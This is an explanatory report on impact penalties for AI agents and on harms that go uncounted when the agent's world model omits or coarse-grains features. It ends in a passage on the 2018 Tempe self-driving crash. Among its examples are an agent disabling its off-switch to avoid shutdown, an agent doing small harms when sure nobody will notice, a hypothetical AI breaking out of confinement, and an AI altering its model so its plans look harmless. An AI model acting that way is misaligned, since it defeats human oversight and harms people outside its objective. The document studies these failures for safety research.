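# Harms to world features an AI agent's model does not represent

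## How an impact penalty reads the world and what it cannot register

An artificial agent can complete its task and still damage its surroundings. A robot carrying a box across a room may break a vase, and a program removing a computer virus may delete unrelated files. A side effect is a change in the real world that the agent causes but that is not part of its task, whether or not the agent predicted it. One proposed remedy is an impact penalty, which the designer subtracts from the agent's reward. The penalty for an action grows with how much the action changes the world, according to the agent's own calculations.

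Both examples come from *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), which also describes an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban on all irreversible acts would stop the agent from cooking. A penalty lets it break the eggs, because the reward for an omelette is large, but still gives it reason to walk around the vase, because the detour is short. The main attraction of the method is that the designer does not have to list eggs, vases or files in advance. However, the method depends on the agent's model of the world, so damage to a person, place or process that the model leaves out may carry no penalty.

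### The agent, its model and the baseline

Most work on impact penalties is in reinforcement learning. At each step the agent takes an action, arrives in a new state and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent's world model is whatever it uses to represent the current situation and predict the effects of its actions, whether engineers wrote it by hand or the agent learned it. The state representation is the set of features, or the vector of numbers, that the world model uses to describe a situation. A warehouse robot might have variables for its own position and for each pallet, but none for the draught it lets in when it opens a door.

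The designer also needs a baseline, the course of events against which change is measured, and a poor choice produces odd behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues tried three baselines in small grid-based simulations. When they used the starting state, an agent in a sushi restaurant lifted a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because eating it would irreversibly change that state. When they used a world in which the agent had never acted, it no longer interfered. But an agent rewarded for saving a vase from the end of a belt would collect the reward and put the vase back, because the vase breaks in the comparison world. The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both faults by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step, so the agent is penalised for each action only once.

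The remaining component is a measure of distance from the baseline. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues introduced, compares how easily the agent could reach each state in the model from its current state with how easily it could have reached it from the baseline. Any reduction in reachability counts as a loss, and the measure is the average loss over all states. An agent that pushes a box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it, can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else. It therefore receives a larger penalty than it would for pushing the box to a spot from which it could move it back.

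Attainable utility preservation (AUP) extends the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, defined the penalty for taking action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl|\,Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\bigr|$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing. Each $i$ is an auxiliary goal, a reward function other than the one for the task, and there are $N$ of them. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward that the agent could collect under goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and from then on pursued goal $i$ as well as possible. The vertical bars make gains in ability count as much as losses. Without them an agent could dodge its own shutdown free of charge, because staying switched on raises its ability to pursue almost anything. The agent then maximises

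$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)},\qquad \text{Scale}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

where $R$ is the task reward and $\lambda$, zero or larger, sets the weight of the penalty. The scale term is the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing, and dividing by it frees the result from the arbitrary units of the goals.

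The basic comparison looks only one step ahead, which is sometimes too short. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. On the first step, disabling the switch and waiting look nearly alike, because an agent that waits can still disable it on the next. The formula gives a penalty of 1 to an act whose full effect on an auxiliary goal of staying on is $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at the discount factor of 0.996 that they used. To fix this, they run the world model several steps forward from both acting and waiting, then compare the end points. With this fix, AUP behaved well in all five of their test environments, where an ordinary learner pushed a crate into a corner and bumped into a human. However, the fix relies more on the model's predictions and still discounts late effects.

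### How harm goes unregistered

Every quantity in these formulas is a function of the model's states. Suppose the model predicts the same future, with the same probabilities, whether the agent takes action $a$ or does nothing. If the auxiliary goals score states, as they did in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, then $Q_i(s,a)$ equals $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$ for every $i$, so the penalty is zero. The relative reachability penalty is also zero, because it compares what the agent can reach from two states that are identical in the model. The real world affects the calculation only through the model's description of it, so both penalties would be zero even if the action had destroyed a village.

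Unregistered harm is damage that leaves the computed penalty the same as if the damage had not happened. It can occur even when the penalty is not zero. If an agent scuffs a floor and poisons a well, but its model has a variable only for the floor, the penalty covers only the scuffed floor.

The simplest cause is an omitted feature, a part of the world for which the state representation has no variable. Engineers leave features out for good reasons, and *A Relative Ignorability Framework for Decision-Relevant Observability in Control Theory* (2025) states one of them precisely. An agent that learns by trial and error can do without part of the state if and only if that part doesn't affect which action is best. The paper demonstrates this with a two-by-two grid in which the agent observes its position but not a hidden "mode". The agent learns the right route when the mode has no effect on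 movement, but a wrong one when one value of the mode reverses every move. "Best" here means best for the agent's reward. A camp beside the road doesn't affect the quickest way to deliver a parcel, so an engineer who removes variables until performance suffers will remove the camp, and the performance figures won't show that anything important is missing.

A model may instead include the right variable but divide its values too coarsely. Coarse-graining means treating many different world states as one state in the model. *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well* (2026) gives an example, though with collision penalties rather than impact penalties. The satellite's planner describes its position by a grid of viewpoints. Drifting saves fuel but leaves the satellite between grid points, where the planner still treats it as being at the last viewpoint. Planning from the wrong position took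 the satellite into a forbidden zone in 32.5% of episodes. A second agent, which learned from penalties for those collisions, almost stopped drifting because it could not tell safe drifts from unsafe ones. It used 12.6 m/s of fuel, against 3.4 m/s for a fuel-aware planner that drifted freely. Merging states can therefore lead to unnoticed harm, or to needless caution if the agent receives a signal of the damage from outside its model.

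An agent's model can also represent a feature in enough detail but wrongly predict how it will change. Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026) give an office example in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*. An agent assigns a piece of equipment to an employee named Alice, and a hidden rule in the company's software changes the equipment's priority. The priority is an ordinary database field, but the software's reply does not mention the change and the agent does not predict it. A later transfer that looks permissible then breaks company policy. According to *World of Workflows* (2026), a benchmark with more than 4,000 such business rules, leading language models consistently fail to predict cascades of this kind.

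The three causes differ in how easily an agent could discover its mistake. If the agent makes a wrong prediction about a feature its model represents, a later observation can contradict it, as when the agent expects one priority and finds another. Omitting a feature does not by itself produce such a contradiction, and merging two states produces one only if the states later behave differently in some way that the model records. Better training on prediction errors therefore helps most with harms that the model could already describe.

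An impact penalty misses some harms even when the agent's model is perfect, and these harms need a different fix. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and spill the coffee inside it, so spilling the coffee while driving is not a departure from the baseline and is not penalized. The model represents the coffee and predicts the spill correctly. A better definition of inaction, such as following the road, would restore the penalty.

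### A penalty that selects the destructive route

An impact penalty that misses some features of the world can make an agent more dangerous than it would be without the penalty. In an invented example, an agent can deliver its cargo by either of two routes. Route A earns 10 and scuffs a floor, which the model represents as a change of 0.5. Route B earns 9 and destroys a camp, but the model has no variable for the camp, so the represented change is 0.

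| Route | Task reward | Represented change | Score with weight 0 | Score with weight 4 | Damage in the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 10 | 8 | scuffed floor |
| B | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | destroyed camp |

With no penalty, the agent takes route A. With a weight of 4, route A scores 10 − 4 × 0.5 = 8 and route B still scores 9, so the penalty makes the agent take the destructive route through the camp. The routes tie at a weight of 2, and route B's lead grows as the weight rises further. If the model had represented the camp, then at a weight of 4 any change there greater than 0.25 would have sent the agent back to route A.

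The example also shows how a natural way of setting the weight can fail. Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer start with a heavy penalty and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is too bold. If the designer starts here at a weight of 100, doing nothing scores 0, route A scores −40 and route B scores 9, so the agent takes route B through the camp on the first trial. The designer finds the cargo delivered and the floor unmarked, and has no reason to look further. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight after each observed loss and prove that a heavy enough weight makes their agent fall back on its baseline action. That result requires every more attractive action to differ from the baseline in at least one of the scores that make up the penalty, and route B's represented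 change includes no such difference.

The numbers are chosen to produce the result. The reversal requires that the represented and unrepresented damage fall on different options, and that the options earn nearly the same reward. How often real tasks meet these conditions is an empirical question.

### Why omitted harms may register after all

A harm outside the model can still affect the penalty in two ways. The first is by later changing something the model does represent. Suppose survivors of the camp block the road the next morning, and the agent has learned from earlier trips that taking route B tends to lead to a blocked road. The model still does not represent the camp, but it predicts the blockade, which hampers many auxiliary goals, so route B now incurs a penalty.

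If the agent doesn't predict the blockade, the stepwise baseline includes it, because by then the road is blocked whether the agent acts or waits. Krakovna and colleagues describe the same problem with an agent that puts a vase on a moving belt. By the time the vase breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Like Turner and colleagues, they address this by running the model forward from both branches, which works only if the model predicts the break.

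Human reactions could be the most useful channel of this sort. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the blog post that proposed AUP, Alexander Turner argues that an agent will be careful if it expects people to switch it off for bad behaviour, since shutdown would leave it unable to pursue nearly any goal. The agent would then have a reason to spare the camp even without a concept of a camp. Turner concedes in the same post that such an agent would still do small bad things when it was practically sure that nobody would find out. The threat of shutdown therefore gives little protection to people who have no way to complain.

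The other way is correlation. Suppose that vehicles that wreck camps usually also crush fences, and that the model has a variable for fences. A penalty on crushed fences will then keep the agent away from most camps, even if nothing in the model links the two. This correlation does not hold in the two-route example, so the penalty pushes the agent toward the wrong route.

Turner's main reason for expecting AUP to protect things that nobody listed is also a claim about correlation. Abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together. Spilt paint hampers every goal that needs a clean floor, and a wrecked machine hampers every goal that needs its products. The hampered goals will often include the one that the designers had in mind but failed to write down, so an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will tend to preserve its ability to pursue the right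 one. Turner and colleagues reason that if abilities were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have side effects", but in the experiments in *Conservative Agency*, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough for AUP to work.

Turner's post gives a deeper explanation based on power, meaning a position from which many goals are easier to achieve. An action with large consequences almost always uses up or gains some power. The post includes a theorem that an agent cannot change its ability to maximise its own utility function without also changing its ability to maximise some other one. It lists "representation-agnostic" among the properties AUP satisfies.

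Random goals work well when the designer does not know which of the model's variables matter, but they cannot protect a variable that the model lacks. The experiments in *Conservative Agency* drew each auxiliary goal at random from functions on the model's states, and any such function gives two worlds the same value when the model describes them alike. If the model describes the world the same way whether a camp is standing or destroyed, every goal assigns both cases the same value, and adding more goals to the thirty that Turner and colleagues used by default would not help. The version in the blog post defines goals over histories of actions and observations, so it does not depend on an engineer's list of features, but the agent still predicts those observations with its own model. Turner acknowledges this problem in part. He writes that near-term agents will need auxiliary goals that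 relate directly to the parts of the environment they should take care of, and he expects AUP to be less robust in less intelligent agents, which are unlikely to model the deep connections between one goal and another.

AUP also measures only the agent's own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out this limitation when it contrasts AUP with the paper's own rule for protecting the recipient of an agent's care. Turner chose the agent's abilities as a proxy because humanity's abilities are much harder to formalise. AUP therefore counts the losses of the camp's inhabitants only insofar as they affect what the agent can do.

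In a comment on Turner's later post *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth made the general point that an agent that maximises expected utility maximises a function of the variables in its world model, not of the world itself. Those variables need not correspond to anything real. For example, some people believe in ghosts, and their utility can depend on how happy the ghosts are. Unregistered harm is the reverse case, in which something real has no variable in the agent's model.

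Wentworth then asked what an impact measure should conserve instead. If it conserves people's expectations of utility, deceiving them can score well, since someone who wrongly thinks the ghosts are happy still expects high utility. If it conserves utility itself, nobody can say what that means when the variable corresponds to nothing real. Turner agreed that the formalism was not sound enough to serve as an explicit objective, and described AUP as an attempt to get around the difficulty by penalising behaviour that leaves people catastrophically disempowered. His notes to the post add that an agent's ontology, its inventory of what exists, cannot be so crude that "everything is a single state", but any ontology that can represent what one cares about will do. In a one-state model, every action leads to the same state, so the penalty is always zero. Similarly, if a model has no variable for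 camps, an action that changes only the camps incurs no penalty.

### The assumption in the literature

Most of the field relies on Turner's condition. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) surveyed the methods then available in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. They report that AUP and methods that reward an agent for staying able to carry out possible future tasks both assume a state representation sufficient to calculate the deviations. Neither applies directly where the representation does not match the environment. Methods that penalise departures from a baseline, such as relative reachability, rely heavily on an accurate representation. They also note that many agents represent only the features their task requires.

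The survey also distinguishes observing a side effect from recognising it as bad. A robot may observe the scratch it has made on a wall without any information that people dislike scratches. Impact penalties were invented for that situation, since they penalise the scratch without judging whether it is bad. They cannot penalise a scratch that the robot cannot observe. For agents with limited representations, Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a workaround in which a person who knows about the side effects leaves the agent unchanged and rearranges its surroundings so that the side effects occur less often.

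The early experiments could not have exposed the weakness. Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to work out what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the planning agents in *Conservative Agency* also had perfect models. The representations therefore included everything the experimenters counted as damage. The results are good evidence about baselines and distance measures, but they provide very little evidence about omitted features. SafeLife, a larger test environment in which researchers computed the penalty from a learned one-number summary, comes closer to real deployment conditions.

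Learning the penalty from people instead of computing it from a formula does not by itself remove the assumption. The robot in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) asks a person for feedback in selected states and learns to predict the severity of side effects from state features. If two situations share all their features, the predictor has to give them the same score, even if a person objects to only one of them.

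Work from 2025 and 2026 has relaxed the assumption mainly by moving away from the classical penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) stays close to that penalty. It penalizes only negative changes, measured against a stepwise inaction baseline, and still computes the penalty from the agent's own estimates of value. Overman and Bayati keep the shape of the AUP formula but replace the $Q_i$ with scores from outside overseers, which may be other models or simple safety checks. An overseer with a wider view could then flag something that the main agent's model omits, though the protection is limited by the overseers' own information.

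*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) compares a penalty on harmful favours with an automatic check that reports downstream errors, in experiments where language-model agents do favours for one another at the expense of an absent team. The penalty made cooperation safer, partly by reducing it. With the check, the agents granted favours at least as often as before, but the rate of harmful favours fell from 43.9% to 25.5% when the check named the files edited in the last round, and to 20.7% when it identified the exact code at fault. The check gave the agents information about consequences they had failed to foresee, which no reweighting of their own predictions could do.

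Gao and colleagues challenge the assumption itself, although their system is not an impact penalty. It starts with an empty list of hidden rules. When a record differs from what the agent expected, a language model proposes which earlier action might have caused this, and a second agent tries that action in a fresh copy of the environment before the system adds the rule to the list. On the World of Workflows benchmark, the system raised the share of tasks completed safely by 5 to 15 percentage points over the strongest rival method of its type. An agent can therefore extend its model to side effects that its tools never reported. But the system mainly searches for information that could change whether an action complies with a written company policy, so it has little to guide it toward effects on people whom no policy mentions.

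## A long list of chosen variables: the low-impact AI proposal

An obvious response to omitted features is to give the agent many more features. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute suggested this in a 2012 blog post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, several years before relative reachability and AUP. He proposed describing the world by a huge number of unrelated measurements, such as the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries. The agent would receive a penalty if its actions made the likely values of these measurements differ from what they would otherwise have been. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) turned the idea into a formal proposal.

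The low-impact AI proposal was meant to prevent harms larger than a broken vase, typically an AI taking control of the Earth's resources to make paperclips. The hope was that with a long enough list of variables, any such plan would incur a large penalty, without anyone having to define what is bad about it.

### How the penalty works

The AI maximises

$$U=u-\mu R$$

where $u$ is the score for its task, $R$ is the impact penalty and $\mu$ sets the penalty's weight. The task score has an upper limit, while the penalty has none. An AI in Armstrong's post gains nothing from making more than a thousand paperclips, so it can't justify an enormous impact by making enormously many.

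The baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to switch the AI on. To give that world a definite probability, Armstrong and Levinstein send the start signal through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write $X$ for the signal getting through and $\neg X$ for the signal being lost. Each possible world $w$ then has a list of values $V_w$, one for each variable, with continuous quantities sorted into ranges. Worlds with the same list belong to the same cell, and the penalty treats them as one world:

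$$R=\max_w\,\bigl|P(V_w\mid X)-P(V_w\mid\neg X)\bigr|$$

$R$ is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one cell. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and they expect to need millions or billions of them. The AI estimates these quantities, so nobody has to measure them. The definitions can be rough, so "the closing numbers" might mean whatever signal comes down a particular wire. However, the designer has to leave out variables that directly reveal whether the AI is running, such as its electricity consumption.

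Taking the maximum can make $R$ tiny even when the AI changes a great deal. With billions of variables, any exact combination of values is extremely improbable whether or not the AI runs. If no cell has a probability above one in a trillion in either case, $R$ cannot exceed one in a trillion, even if the AI shifts all the probability to cells that would otherwise have been impossible. Adding variables makes this worse. Armstrong's 2012 version avoids the problem by adding up the differences over all the cells, and Armstrong and Levinstein allow that "softer" alternatives to the maximum could work. *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel's 2023 review of the field, restates the idea in terms of the variables' values. The penalty there is the expected size of the largest change in any variable, so a big change in one variable is penalized more than a small one.

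### Why the description has to be coarse

Penalising every difference between the two worlds would not change the AI's behaviour. An exact description of a world includes whether the AI is running in it, so every exact world has a probability of zero either given $X$ or given $\neg X$. The differences in probability therefore add up to 2 whatever the AI does, and subtracting the same amount from every plan's score leaves the plans in the same order.

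Leaving the AI itself out of the description would not help for long. Every act disturbs nearby particles, which disturb others, and in chaotic systems such as the weather these small disturbances grow. Armstrong points out that the species of a plant in his back garden affects the positions of atoms in the sun within eight minutes. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that gives a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which tips a very close election. They don't want to count this as high impact, since many other minor events could also have tipped the election.

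The proposal counts only differences that the AI can predict. The AI estimates the probability of an outcome if it runs and if it doesn't, then subtracts one from the other. Suppose it can predict that running will move a hurricane, but not where to. The probability of a hurricane in any given place is then the same in both cases, and the penalty stays small. If the AI instead estimated directly how different the two worlds would be, the estimate would be large.

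Restricting what the agent can model may be the easiest way to avoid the problem of chaotic effects. Armstrong and Levinstein note that an AI's limitations help their scheme, because an AI that cannot predict an outcome precisely will give it similar probabilities in both cases. An agent that cannot perceive air molecules will also treat all their arrangements as the same, much as people do. But the same limitation may also prevent it from perceiving a poisonous gas, and a weaker model makes the agent less useful. The designer also loses control over which distinctions disappear. Armstrong expects any realistic AI to rely on averages such as temperature and pressure, so it will do some coarse-graining beyond that specified in the list.

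### The objections in the discussion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Armstrong's post that a penalty of this kind would lead an AI to seek more power. An AI that must keep billions of variables on their expected course has a reason to control anything that might disturb them. He imagined it deploying nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out the chaotic effects of its own existence. Paul Christiano, who had helped Armstrong with the post, replied that the AI can always do nothing. If the task is worth at most 1, the AI will reject any plan with an expected penalty above 1. The designer therefore needs a penalty that is reliably at least 1 for nanotechnology but low enough for some useful action to be worth taking.

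Yudkowsky then described an AI that answers yes-or-no questions about mathematics. Its answer makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. Realising this, the AI breaks out and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Christiano replied that the penalty depends on what the AI believes. A hurricane results from an astronomical number of small events, and unless the AI knows almost all of them, one sneeze barely changes its forecast.

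A commenter called wedrifid replaced the sneeze with a chain of events that an AI could foresee. The AI's answer amounts to a proof of a theorem, which leads to a discovery in physics and then to a new energy technology. Refusing to answer might have an even larger effect, since it would show how much the answer mattered. Yudkowsky gave a more everyday example, in which the AI foresees that its answer will end a researcher's relationship and goes to great lengths to bring the couple back together.

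Christiano fell back on a much narrower design. The AI works in an insulated box, and its penalty covers only effects outside the box during the next hour. After half an hour, its operators destroy everything in the box except a small register, which they read when the hour is over. Yudkowsky asked what the impact measure added to a one-hour horizon, a short output and a destroyed computer. Christiano said he was only formalising "stay in the box" and doubted that the more general notion Armstrong wanted was possible.

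His argument about beliefs seems to work well for the hurricane, but it does not help with consequences the AI can predict. There, an AI that wants to restore the listed variables may do so in ways that harm things the list leaves out.

### A town lost in the rounding

Coarse-graining also has a drawback when the AI is not trying to restore anything. Armstrong warned that it might lead to "grouping together of worlds that we would find very different". In an invented example, a region has 8.2 million inhabitants, and the list records its population to the nearest million. The AI builds a reservoir that drowns a town of 40,000 people. The population falls to 8.16 million, which still rounds to 8 million, so an AI that is certain of both figures registers no change in this variable.

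An AI that is less certain of the population would register the loss. Suppose it thinks the population is equally likely to be anywhere between 7.7 and 8.7 million. Without the reservoir, the record has an 80% chance of showing 8 million rather than 9 million. The reservoir lowers the whole range by 40,000, which raises that chance to 84% and reduces the record's expected value by exactly 40,000. A better-informed AI can therefore receive a smaller penalty for drowning the town.

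Recording the population to the nearest thousand would reveal the loss. But if the AI then settled 40,000 newcomers elsewhere in the region, the total would no longer show that people had drowned.

Coarse variables can also reveal harm that finer ones miss. Suppose an agent releases a poison that gives each of a district's million residents a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. A variable for any one resident would barely change, but the expected number of deaths in the district would rise by 100. The agent would register this harm even though it couldn't predict who would die.

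Armstrong and Levinstein use many variables. A town also uses electricity, pays taxes and buys strawberries, and one of those figures may be close enough to the edge of its range to change. A variable can be useful without mattering in itself. Naiff and Goel make a similar point about the moon, whose disappearance people would be right to treat as a large impact even if they cared only about the effects on other things. A list of facts about the world also has an advantage over AUP, which counts only changes in what the agent can do. However, the list is meant to catch an AI before it makes sweeping changes to the world, and one town may be too small to disturb variables chosen at that scale.

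The designer also cannot choose the variables by physical size alone. Naiff and Goel report a later argument by Armstrong in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth, causing the planets' orbits to deviate significantly within a billion years. Killing every human would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. Someone therefore has to decide which differences matter, and the proposal was meant to avoid that kind of judgement.

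Like any impact penalty, a list of well-chosen variables works only if the AI predicts their values correctly. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that changes in how the AI processes its inputs might change what $R$ measures. Naiff and Goel add that the AI would have an incentive to alter its model until its plans appeared harmless. They found little research on how impact measures behave when the model is imperfect or changes, a question they consider as important as the choice of baseline or measure.

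### Measures without a list

Armstrong and Levinstein also proposed to measure how much it matters to know that the AI was switched on. They take a large set $\mathcal U$ of utility functions, which score possible futures, and a large set $\mathcal F$ of other facts about the world. The penalty is the largest difference that knowing $X$ makes to the expected value of any of these functions, given any selection $\mathcal S$ of the other facts:

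$$R=\max_{u'\in\mathcal U,\;\mathcal S\subset\mathcal F}\bigl|\mathbb E(u'\mid\mathcal S\cup X)-\mathbb E(u'\mid\mathcal S\cup\neg X)\bigr|$$

This penalty counts the loss of the drowned town, however coarse the population record is, if the AI foresees the loss and one of the functions gives weight to the town. The set therefore has to contain such a function. Armstrong and Levinstein want the set to represent more or less everything that humans may care about, and suggest that the AI or another superintelligence could select it. AUP's randomly chosen goals, by contrast, need not resemble human concerns.

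Another of Armstrong and Levinstein's measures is whether anyone could later detect that the AI had been active. If nobody today can tell whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little impact. In the formal version, an ideal reasoner has access to a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years on. Such a reasoner might always find some trace of the AI, so they instead ask what proportion of the data, chosen at random, it would need before one hypothesis (that the AI was active, or that it was not) became ten times as likely as the other.

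Their formula sets $R$ equal to that proportion, which reverses the intended penalty. An AI that leaves traces everywhere is easy to detect from a small sample, so it would receive a small penalty. Using one minus the proportion would fix this. The harder problem is that the amount of evidence a harm leaves is a poor measure of how bad it is. For example, a hermit's death alters far less of the future's data than a new motorway does.

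The paper also considers comparing only the general shapes of the two probability distributions, such as their averages, spread and number of peaks. This needs no list of variables, but the distribution could have the same shape with or without the town.

All these measures make it hard to get useful work out of the AI, since people will notice whatever it achieves. One remedy in the paper exempts the AI's message to its operators from the penalty by assuming the same message $O$ in both worlds that the penalty compares. If the message persuades the operators to flood a valley, they flood it in both worlds and the penalty does not change. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that the message itself can still be very dangerous, and intend the penalty to stop the AI from affecting the world in any other way.

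### What happens to attributes left out of an objective

None of these proposals includes a proof of what happens to whatever the designer leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove such a result for a simplified world with $L$ attributes. People's utility $U$ rises continuously with every attribute. The robot's objective, or proxy, depends on only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The robot keeps changing the world to increase the proxy, which either reaches its highest possible value or, if it has none, grows without limit.

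The attributes compete for shared resources. A state $s$ is possible only if $C(s)\le 0$, where $C$ rises with every attribute, so lowering one attribute frees resources that the robot can use to raise another. The robot's objective does not reward harm to the attributes it omits, but lowering them provides resources. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its objective rewards.

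Whether that final state is bad depends on what people lose. The main theorem requires that, for every utility level $u$, the states that are possible and have utility of at least $u$ form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can satisfy this condition. If the condition holds and at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any chosen level. The condition is also necessary, because without it some incomplete proxy and some path for the robot would avoid this outcome.

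The proof extends the argument about supplies. Among all possible states worth at least $u$, consider the one with the highest proxy score. The robot can still raise that score by lowering an omitted attribute and raising a mentioned one. If it keeps raising the score, it must therefore end up in states worth less than $u$.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four values. Their squares can add up to at most 100. The system's proxy for utility includes only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, total utility is 16. If the system lowers diversity and well-being equally to raise revenue and engagement equally, utility rises to 20, when all four values are 5, and then falls to about 14.1, when revenue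 and engagement are about 7.07 each and the other two are zero.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the theorem as an argument for limiting how hard a system optimises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also take it as support for impact penalties. They show that if a robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitable proxy is an equal gain in utility. But they describe keeping a large and unknown set of attributes fixed as a fundamentally difficult problem.

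### A penalty that covers only some of them

An impact penalty based on an incomplete list protects some attributes and ignores others. In the content example, suppose the designer adds a penalty heavy enough to keep diversity at 7 but leaves out well-being. The theorem's argument still applies because it requires an objective that ignores at least one attribute and always rises with another. The new objective ignores well-being and rises with revenue. The table assumes that no attribute can fall below zero.

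| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 16 |
| Revenue and engagement reach 5, no penalty | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Revenue and engagement reach 5, diversity protected | 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 18 |
| End, no penalty | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |
| End, diversity protected | 5.05 | 5.05 | 7 | 0 | 17.1 |

Protecting diversity shifts all of the loss to well-being. When revenue and engagement reach 5, well-being has fallen to 1 instead of 5, much as the penalty in the two-route example pushed the agent toward the camp. The final total is still higher with the partial penalty than without it, because well-being can lose only 7 points here. The theorem predicts a disaster only when an unprotected attribute can fall much further.

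The argument no longer works if the robot can finish its task. An AI whose task is to make only a thousand paperclips has no use for extra resources once it has made them, so nothing drives the unprotected attributes to their minimum. This favours the limited task score in Armstrong and Levinstein's design. The AI may still damage an unprotected attribute while making the thousand, and if several methods score equally well, it has no reason to choose the one that spares the town. A heavy enough penalty on changes in the task attributes themselves would also stop the robot from pursuing them indefinitely.

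The theorem also assumes shared resources. A reservoir that displaces a town fits this assumption because both need the valley. A robot that scratches a wall in passing gains nothing from the scratch, so the theorem gives no reason to expect more scratches as the robot improves. The theorem further assumes that the robot reaches the best possible value of its objective. A robot that does not know which resources it could take from an unrepresented attribute might not take them, although it could still discover by trial and error that certain actions increase that value.

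Recording a variable coarsely protects it only partly. If a region's population of 8.2 million is rounded to the nearest million, the AI could let it drop to just over 7.5 million, a loss of almost 700,000 people, before the recorded figure changed. A heavy enough penalty for changing that figure would keep the AI from letting the population fall further. If the list omits population altogether, the penalty does not limit the loss at all.

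## People a vehicle's software misrepresented: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

Unlike a list of variables that fails to protect a town by omitting it, a self-driving car's software has a category for people, since a car that ignored them would fail at its task. In two accidents, the software still misrepresented a pedestrian who was in front of the car or underneath it. An Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, and a driverless Cruise taxi dragged another woman along a San Francisco street in 2023.

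The published record contains no sign that either car used an impact penalty. But investigators reconstructed much of what each car's software computed, so we can ask what the penalty would have been if it were calculated from the same internal state. The answers here are this report's analysis, not the findings of any investigation. They assume a simple rule that penalizes the car's planned action for any predicted damage to an object beyond the damage predicted if the car braked to a stop in its lane. The rule treats all objects alike, so a person labelled as a bicycle gets the same protection as one labelled as a person.

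### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo was driving itself along a lit road at about 45 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a point with no crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a timed record of how the software represented her.

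The software labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then assigned the object a goal typical of its label, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane, and predicted a path from that goal and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

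| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Hypothetical penalty for the planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, outside the car's path | zero |
| 5.2 | other | stationary, outside the car's path | zero |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary, outside the car's path | zero |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane to the left | zero |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and the left lane | zero |
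| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary, outside the car's path | zero |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | zero |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | zero, because the car planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane, in its path | above zero |
| 0.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane, in its path | slightly above zero |

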